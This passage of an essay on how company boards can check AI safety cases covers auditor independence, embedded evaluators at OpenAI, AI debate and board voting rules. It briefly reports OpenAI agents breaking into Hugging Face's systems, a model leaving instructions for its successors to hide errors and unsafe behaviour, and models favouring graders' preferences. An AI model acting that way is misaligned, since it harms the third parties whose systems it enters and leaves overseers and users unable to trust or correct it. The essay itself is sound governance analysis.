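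Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still look at the sky on the day of a predicted eclipse. But AI catastrophes are rare, so a careless assessor could call 20 models safe and have a perfect record. A board could get a more useful record by asking for predictions that it can check soon. For instance, the assessor could predict which tasks nobody will get the model to do within three months of its release.

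A board can change an expert's interests by deciding who hires him and what happens after he delivers bad news, but it can't do much about his arguments, credentials or past.

### What makes a check independent

Whether a check is independent depends on who selects the assessor, who pays, what access the assessor gets, who receives the report and who may edit it.

Who chooses the assessor matters even if every assessor is honest. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a particular unsafe case, independently of the others. If the board picks one at random, the unsafe case has a 20% chance of being accepted. If the proposer can learn all five assessors' views first and hire one who favors the case, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

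Payment creates a milder version of the same problem, because an assessor who hopes for more work will avoid upsetting whoever awards it. A board can reduce this pressure by paying a fixed fee from its own budget and choosing the next assessor itself.

Without access, even a highly skilled assessor may have to take the developer's word. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed that the safeguards worked. An assessor may also need to keep some information from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by the auditing organisation AVERI in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, so it can't train a model to pass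 them.

If the assessor's report goes to executives first, the board may receive only a summary, and caveats can disappear, as they did at NASA. The assessor should be able to send the full report to the board and answer the board's questions without the proposer in the room.

Editing by the developer is harder to rule out, because developers have legitimate secrets. METR (2026) noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. A public report may need some cuts, but the board's copy shouldn't, because the board already oversees the company's secrets.

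### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such arrangements matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have to submit yearly environmental audits. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and assigned about half at random to the new system for two years. In this group:

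- each plant received an auditor chosen at random;
- auditors earned a fixed fee from a central fund;
- a separate team measured some of the emissions again, without warning the auditors which;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When the researchers had the plants measured again, 59% exceeded it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. If the auditors never failed a plant that met the limit, 52 of every 93 passes were false, so a plant that passed was more likely than not to be breaking the law.

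Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not simply that honest auditors ended up in one group. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The trial made all its changes at once, so its results don't show whether a board should begin with selection, payment or repeat measurements. Safety cases are also harder to audit than chimneys, because an engineer can measure how much dust a chimney emits, but no instrument measures whether an argument is sound. A board could still copy the repeat measurements by paying a second team to rerun a few randomly chosen tests from each safety case. This would catch false or careless results, but not a badly designed test that both teams ran correctly.

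MINT Research reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. If developers can choose and pay the auditors as they like, the arrangement will be much like Gujarat's old system. The audits will also check compliance, not whether a safety case is sound.

### Engineers and auditors inside the organisation

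After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, investigators found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. They recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them, so a manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would need its permission. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

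NASA set up such an authority and reorganised it in 2006 into separate lines for engineering, safety and health. People in these lines can appeal against a project manager's decision, up to the head of the agency. That summer, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials did not try to stop the flight, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he had heard the objection from the people who made it. The officials who launched Challenger did not know that the engineers objected.

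In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies borrow from finance by setting up a team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. The team would look for weaknesses in how the company manages risk, give directors a more accurate view of that risk, and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. Schuett presents this as an obvious first step that may not be enough.

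Permanent staff would have advantages over visitors because they could learn how the company works, attend meetings and follow up a warning months later. But internal auditors usually assess processes, so to check the safety case itself, the team would need people who can build and test models. The company would probably have to recruit them from the same small pool as the proposers. The board would also have to control the team's pay and promotion, or the team would depend on the executives it audits.

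### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Some AI safety organisations want outside assessors to have much of the access that employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company before its release, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover. Apollo Research points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problems behind the break-in arose much earlier in development than the final tests.

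On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo and Transluce show how much the agreements differ.

| Term | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors would detect it | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
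| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Relevant code, data, training runs and checkpoints, within an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| OpenAI's control over people | Selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest some | Approves the members of Transluce's team |
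| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and passages that thezvi quotes. Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

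METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two also have a preliminary agreement for a study of OpenAI's monitors, but have not settled its scope.

Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, and will publish some of what they learn. This looks like contract work to thezvi. A company that helps improve a model may do a lot for safety, but if it also assessed the result, it would be partly judging its own work.

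Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce therefore has no fee to protect, but it still needs OpenAI's approval for each request for further access. The two organisations have also not finalised the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027. An assessor that can't work without access has reason to fear losing it, much as a paid auditor fears losing a client.

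The agreements do protect the assessors in some useful ways. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

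### The dispute over access

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate and gives different assessors very different terms. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, recalls asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's promise.

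OpenAI presents the agreements as a beginning. On 9 October, it said in a statement reproduced by Financial Express that it was committed to embedding external assessors. Boise State Public Radio reported that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said in November that assessors were getting "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims in question. This defence has some merit, since an assessor testing one claim doesn't need every document in the company, and each extra person with access to a model's files makes them harder to protect. But an assessor who sees only material related to an agreed claim is unlikely to discover that it was the wrong claim to test.

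EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". One of Apollo's four claims is about behaviour during internal use, which training data from a single run could not establish. The research group Nightingale expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

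Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said that assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had denied Apollo something essential or the two were still negotiating. A board committee could find out by asking both sides for Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers.

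Anthropic made the pledge first, but according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on it. In METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, outsiders got confidential documents and answers from staff, but no team spent months inside the company. The Google pilot protects an evaluator's prompts, which is useful but much narrower than giving evaluators an employee's access.

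At least one of OpenAI's assessors, Transluce, will give its complete, unredacted findings directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a considerable strength, because executives can't shorten the report before the committee reads it. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI and can then go up to executives and the committee. If that is not enough, Transluce can approach the committee directly. But Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests in general and has no power over any release. Its findings will help the committee only if they arrive before it has to decide on a model they apply to, and if its members can understand them.

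### AI systems as aids to lay reviewers

A board that receives a long technical report might ask an AI system to explain and criticise it. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this method by asking people questions about stories they had not read. The AI debaters had read the stories and could quote them. People who judged the debates answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without this help.

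The benefit was smaller on subjects people already had strong opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some talked to two AI advisers who took opposite sides, and others talked to a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over the single adviser, but the judges still got about three in ten answers wrong. A director who already wants to approve a release may be more like these judges than like someone with no opinion about a story.

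Both experiments used questions with known answers. No one can look up whether a new model is safe, and the decisive fact may be missing from every document the debaters can quote. A debater can also build a long argument from many plausible steps, one of which is wrong, while the opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate designed to prevent it, but they supported it with mathematical proofs rather than trials with human judges.

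AI reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the model they review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A board that uses a rival's model as the reviewer instead of the developer's own therefore gains some independence, but less than it might expect.

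Using a close relative of the model under review carries a further risk, because the reviewer may itself be inclined to hide problems. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo Research also mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured their graders' preferences as reinforcement learning went on. A reviewer with that tendency might tell directors what they seem to want to hear.

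The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material and so little time that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. He could recognise bad output because he knew the subject, which a lay director would find much harder to do.

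She can reduce this problem by using AI to look for defeaters. If it reports that the testers used poor tools, she can ask an engineer to check, and a false alarm wastes only the engineer's time. An all-clear is much harder to verify. Suppose she is 70% confident that a safety case is sound, and the AI finds nothing wrong. If it would have found a flaw in 60% of unsound cases, and never raises false alarms, her confidence should rise to 85%. If it shares the developer's blind spots and would have found a flaw in only 10% of unsound cases, her confidence should rise only to 72%. The board can estimate how often the AI finds flaws by having an engineer plant errors in old safety cases, as researchers did with medical papers, although this won't test whether it catches mistakes that the engineer would also miss.

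## Rules for discussion, voting and signing

When a director learns from an assessor or an engineer that the testers used poor tools, she still has to tell her colleagues, and they have to consider it when they vote. Groups often fail at both. Researchers have tested several rules that might help, though mostly on students, drug reviewers and surgeons rather than company directors.

### Facts that only one member knows

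Suppose three directors have to decide whether to release a model, and they know the following.

| Fact | Who knows it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed all 40 attempts to break into the test network. | All three | Release |
| The company's monitors caught every misuse in a trial. | All three | Release |
| The testers gave the model poor tools. | The engineer | Delay |
| The contract with the largest customer forbids monitoring. | The lawyer | Delay |
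| Criminals have already used a rival's similar model in an attack. | The former police officer | Delay |

Suppose three directors all know the same two reasons to release, and each also knows a different reason to delay. Each director knows more reasons to release than to delay, so each leans towards release. Together, they know three reasons to delay and only two to release. If all the reasons carry equal weight, the board should delay, but no director can see this alone. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

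Discussion may not help much, because facts that every director knows are more likely to come up than facts that only one knows. If each director has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all three comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. If each of the three reasons to delay is known to a different director, all three come up in only 2.7% of meetings (0.3³).

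In a laboratory experiment reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When every student had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information about that candidate's strengths among the members, only 18% did.

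Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups also did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew.

Paying people to choose well does not ensure that they will. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment in which members had the same goals and earned money for a good choice, and most groups still chose badly. More discussion also doesn't help if it only covers what everyone already knows. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that all members knew, but the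 quality of their decisions depended only on how many of the remaining facts they discussed.

Experimenters set up hidden profiles on purpose, so these studies can't show how often real boards face one. There is some reason to expect them, though, because the proposer writes the papers that every director reads, so the shared facts will tend to favour approval. Doubts are more likely to come from one director's own experience or from a conversation in a corridor.

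### Writing down doubts before the meeting

A simple remedy is for each director to send the chair a list of relevant facts and doubts a few days before the meeting, and for the chair to circulate all the lists. Everyone then learns the engineer's fact about the tools, even if she would not have had a chance to mention it in the meeting. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case began in a similar way.

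Directors should leave their verdicts out of these lists. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned at the start what the others preferred paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards and made worse decisions. If five lists all end with "I support release", the directors may hardly read the rest.

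Even complete lists would not be enough, because people tend to judge new facts by whether they fit what they already think. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason alone, even if they exchanged every fact. Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues found in *Biased information search in group decision making* that the more members favoured the same option before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred to read information that supported it. A chair who receives five favourable lists should therefore ask for more evidence against the plan rather than shorten the meeting.

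It also helps if members know who is the expert on what. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) found that groups brought up more facts that only one member knew when the experimenter had told everyone which member knew most about which candidate. A board could do the same by giving each director one part of the safety case and telling everyone who has which part.

### Voters who follow earlier voters

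The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, consults committees of outside experts on difficult cases. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another. In 1999, a committee considered the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later because of heart risks. When the chairman asked one member to vote first, she said she had been hoping not to go first on such a difficult question.

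Later voters have an easier task because they can follow the others, which can be sensible. Suppose that good and bad drugs are equally common, and that each of a committee's eleven members has an 80% chance of judging a drug correctly on her own. If the first two vote yes, the third should think it 80% likely that the drug is good even if her own reading of the data says no, because two judgements outweigh one. She therefore votes yes, as does everyone after her, so the eleven recorded votes in favour rest on the judgement of two people.

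If members follow each other in this way, the majority is wrong 5.9% of the time. If all eleven vote at once on their own judgement, it is wrong 1.2% of the time. (The first figure assumes that a member votes on her own reading when the evidence is evenly balanced.)

Real committees talk before they vote, so the effect should be weaker. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, tried to measure it with 10,466 votes that FDA committee members cast between 1996 and 2014. In August 2007, the FDA made members vote simultaneously instead of one after another, and the share of unanimous votes fell from 48% to 29%. Harder questions after 2007 might also have contributed to the drop, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of how members vote when they can and cannot see earlier votes. They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only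 about 9% of the sequential votes differed from what the member would have chosen alone.

Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to be swayed (55% against 38%). A board that brings in a guest expert for one decision should therefore avoid letting her hear the others' verdicts first. In the model, simultaneous voting leads to better decisions, especially when members have poor information.

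A lay director may be right to follow an engineer who understands the tests. She can learn the engineer's view and the reasons for it during the discussion, so she doesn't need to see how the other directors vote.

The change in voting seems to have affected the discussion too. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou studied transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings for *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. They expected that members who could not count on seeing their colleagues' votes would try harder to learn those colleagues' views before voting. After the change, discussions covered a wider range of subjects, members spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of questions they addressed to each other by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous votes.

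Chan and Markou also looked at what happened to the drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved.

| Later outcome | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The drug left the market for reasons of safety or efficacy | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| A drug without a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind, received one | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |
| A drug that already had a boxed warning received a stronger one | 22.2% (6 of 27) | 18.2% (14 of 77) |

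The committees did not become stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it. But every committee changed at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and problems with the newer drugs had less time to emerge. When Chan and Markou adjusted for the shorter time, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. That fall could be partly because more drugs had a boxed warning from the start (53%, up from 39%). The committees may have become better at spotting risks, or the FDA may have grown more cautious after Vioxx.

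Simultaneous voting also ensures that everyone votes on the same question. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, read the transcripts of 737 spoken votes and found that many amounted to "yes, but". In 2005, a committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. Four of the 17 attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. They had therefore answered a different question from the FDA's, and without them the vote would have been 13 to 15.

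In another meeting, on the painkiller Celebrex, a member asked whether he could vote yes for short-term use and no for long-term use. The chair told him to choose, and he voted no. But the chair let four others vote yes "in the short term", or similar, and counted them as plain yeses. Conditional votes changed the result of only one of the 38 questions that Urfalino and Costa studied, because most majorities were large. But conditional votes could easily decide a close vote on releasing a model. A director who would approve "if the company repeats the tests with better tools" is against releasing the model today. The chair should count her vote as a no, or put her condition into a new motion for everyone to vote on.

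Urfalino and Costa distinguish between sharing reasons, which members should do freely, and sharing judgements, which can wait until everyone has voted. FDA committee members now vote first and explain their votes afterwards.

Speaking order may matter even when everyone votes at once. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined one FDA panel on medical devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. Early speakers may have shaped the majority's view before the others spoke. A chair could draw lots for the speaking order, or ask the people with the most doubts to begin.

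### Appointed critics and real ones

A secret or simultaneous vote helps a director who already has doubts. If nobody seems to have any, the board can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose task is to argue against the plan.

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared the use of a devil's advocate with other methods by having groups of business students solve a strategy problem. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups told to reach a consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again. *Uncovering hidden profiles* also reports better decisions but more personal conflict in groups with a devil's advocate. It recommends the method only for teams that already argue constructively, and warns that the method may help less when the hidden facts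 are harder to piece together.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who sincerely disagreed with the group to three versions of a devil's advocate, a critic appointed to disagree. People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than people who faced any of the devil's advocates.

These results are consistent, since a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and worse than someone who really disagrees. But Nemeth and colleagues measured the ideas people produced, not whether groups reached the right decision. Later hidden-profile experiments provide better evidence on decisions. Groups whose members initially preferred different options found the best one more often than groups that began in agreement. This was true even when nobody initially preferred the best option, and the benefit was larger when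 somebody did.

Real dissent probably works better than a devil's advocate because the other directors can't dismiss it as a performance. A sincere dissenter will also keep objecting after a weak answer, while a devil's advocate can stop once she has done her duty. If she stops there, the other directors may feel that they have considered both sides and become more confident in the plan.

Before a board assigns a director to argue against a plan, it can look for people who actually oppose it. The chair can ask each director privately whether they would vote no today, which also reduces the risk that directors hide their doubts because each wrongly believes the others have none. She can also ask the company's safety staff which of them most opposes the release, and invite that person to the meeting. If no one opposes the plan, an outside team with weeks to build a case against it is likely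 to find more problems than a director assigned to argue against it for one evening.

In a premortem, everyone imagines that the plan has already failed badly and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. It makes criticism part of the task, so a director can describe a disaster without seeming disloyal. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. The experiment behind this figure, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), found only that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. It did not establish that the extra reasons were correct.

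Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had students assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were too confident before. No good study shows that boards which use premortems avoid more disasters. The exercise takes ten minutes, so a board loses little by trying it, but it should not count the result as a check of the safety case.

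### Thresholds set before the results arrive

A board may begin by wanting 99% confidence that a model is safe and settle for 92% once the launch is a week away. In the persuasion example, lowering the threshold this way would let through many more unsafe plans. The board can guard against this by writing down, before anyone runs the tests, which result would justify release.

Medicine offers some evidence that this works. Around 2000, researchers running large American heart-disease trials began to register their main outcome publicly before they had results, so they could no longer pick whichever outcome looked best. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after this change. The treatment showed a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 earlier trials, but in only two of the 25 later ones. Other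 things also changed over these decades, including the standard of ordinary care, but such a large drop suggests that many of the earlier successes came from researchers being free to choose the outcome after seeing the results.

A threshold also needs a rule for unclear results, which determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose again that there are 1,000 plans, 300 of them unsafe, and that the tests give a clear and correct answer for half of the unsafe plans and half of the safe ones.

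| Rule for unclear results | Safe plans approved | Unsafe plans approved | Safe plans held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unless someone shows the plan is unsafe | 700 | 150 | 0 |
| Refuse until the proposer shows the plan is safe | 350 | 0 | 350 |

The evidence is the same in both rows. Putting the burden on the proposer keeps out 150 unsafe plans but also holds back 350 safe ones, at least until the proposer runs better tests. If approving an unsafe plan does nine times as much harm as approving a safe one does good, as in the earlier example, the second rule is much better. It also gives the proposer a reason to make the tests clearer, whereas under the first rule he benefits from confusion.

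The burden of proof can shift without anyone deciding that it should. Robert Lund, the Thiokol manager whose colleague told him to take off his engineering hat, later told the Rogers Commission that his company usually had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol instead tried to prove that the booster would fail, and could not.

The main weakness of pre-set thresholds is that the proposer often writes them and can revise them. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models of that kind to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher sceptical of safety cases, drew attention to the change.

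Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold. A rule that tied Anthropic forever to autonomy tests that had become too easy for Opus 4.6 would have been useless. A board could allow revisions but require that someone other than the proposer approve them, and that they apply only from the next model. If a change can't wait, the directors should at least see whether the model would have passed under the old threshold. If it would have failed, they would know they were lowering the standard and could ask why.

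The registration of medical trials shows how much depends on enforcement. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine reported exactly the outcomes they had specified in advance. Most of the others dropped some outcomes or added new ones without explanation, although anyone could have compared the articles with the register.

### Names, reasons and personal liability

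The chair can avoid the volunteer's dilemma, in which each director waits for another to act, by assigning sub-claim B to one director. The others then know whom to ask about it, and that director can sign for the work she did.

A director should sign a statement of what she did and did not check. "I approve the safety case" could mean that she repeated the tests or that she trusted the executives, as QinetiQ trusted BAE about the Nimrod. She could instead write that she interviewed two testers, had an engineer rerun five of the 40 attempts and did not examine the monitors. The next reader would then know that nobody on the board had checked the monitors.

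The act of signing alone is unlikely to achieve much. A well-known experiment by Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, before they start. The same team could not replicate the result in a larger study, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

Asking for reasons has better support. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments in which people had to justify their decisions. People thought more carefully if they knew in advance that they would have to explain their decision process to an audience whose views they did not know. If they learned this only after committing themselves to a decision, they mostly looked for arguments to defend it. Directors should therefore write down their reasons before the vote and read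 them out after it. Reasons that a company secretary writes for the minutes a week later are of little use.

Britain has made individual managers in banking answerable to regulators. After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the responsible manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

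The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved people's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and could not know how their managers would have behaved otherwise. It is more plausible that the statements made it clearer who was responsible for what, since they set out each person's responsibilities.

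One case under the regime closely resembles a release decision. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that a supplier was ready. The supplier had assured the bank that it was, but relying on that assurance was no defence. The regulator reached this conclusion about one man's duty to check without a public inquiry, which the Nimrod case had needed.

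But the fine came five years after the failure, and regulators have punished few people this way. Personal liability can also do harm if managers respond by collecting reassuring documents or avoiding bad news. The law can reduce this danger by judging whether a manager took reasonable steps at the time, rather than whether the plan failed. Even so, a director who fears punishment may prefer to sign for a process she can prove took place rather than for a technical argument that might be wrong.

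### Rules that people follow in name only

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports on eight hospitals around the world where surgical teams began pausing at three points in each operation to go through a list of 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%.

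Ontario's government then pushed all its hospitals to use a checklist and made them publish how often they did so. The hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and complications hardly changed. About 690 patients died in the later period, compared with the roughly 400 who would have died if the checklist had cut deaths by as much as it seemed to in 2009.

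Part of the gap may come from the first study, which had no comparison group and used hospitals that had volunteered. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent. But Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote an editorial on the Ontario results, thought the most likely explanation was that many teams were not really using the checklist.

Direct observation makes this plausible. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist: More Than Checking a Box*, watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the checklist every time. On average, the teams carried out four of the 13 checks due before the first cut, and they never completed the full list.

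A company can adopt every rule in this section without changing its results much. Directors can submit lists that say "no concerns", the chair can invite a critic who has already lost the argument, and a named director can sign after skimming a summary. The minutes would still show that the company followed the rules. The board may not find out for years whether its checks worked, whereas a surgical team can tell within days whether something went wrong.

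Someone has to watch how the board uses its rules. An observer who reports to the whole board could record how many doubts directors raised, how many of those led to a new test or a condition on approval, and how long the people named to check parts of the plan spent on them. The company should not turn these numbers into targets, or directors will raise doubts just to meet them.

### An agenda for a release decision

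The following agenda is for a board of five deciding whether to release the model from the earlier example. It assumes that the board can set its own timetable and already has an independent assessor.

| When | What happens | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | The board records which tools the testers must use, which result would justify release and that an unclear result means no. | Shifting standards |
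| Four weeks before the vote | The full safety case and the assessor's uncut report arrive. The chair gives each part of the case to a named director, with an engineer to help her. | Lost responsibility |
| One week before | Each director sends the chair her facts and doubts, without a verdict. The chair circulates them all and asks each director privately if she would vote no. | Facts that only one member knows |
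| Meeting, first hour | The board discusses the doubts that only one director raised. The named directors report, and the assessor answers questions without the proposer in the room. | Facts that only one member knows |
| Next 40 minutes | The person who most opposes the release makes her case, and the proposer replies. | Missing dissent |
| Next 10 minutes | Everyone writes down one way the release could end in disaster, and the chair reads these out. | Missing dissent |
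| Last 30 minutes | The chair reads out the threshold and the exact motion. Directors write down their reasons, vote at the same moment and then read their reasons aloud. | Following earlier voters |
| After the vote | Each director signs a note of what she checked and what she took on trust. | Lost responsibility |

The evidence is strongest for circulating facts that not every member has and for voting at the same time. It is weakest for the premortem, so the premortem is limited to ten minutes.

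Suppose the testers report that the model failed all 40 attempts. The director responsible for sub-claim B spends two days with an engineer and learns that the testers used basic tools because better ones were not ready in time. She adds this to her list, and the lawyer mentions the contract that forbids monitoring. At the meeting, an executive argues that better tools would probably have made no difference. He may be right, but the board had required in writing that the testers use the best tools a criminal could obtain, so it treats the result as unclear and answers no.

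One director wants to vote "yes, provided they repeat the tests". The chair explains that this is a different motion. The board votes down the release. The directors then vote, again simultaneously, to meet in three weeks if by then the testers have repeated the 40 attempts with better tools and the company has renegotiated the contract.

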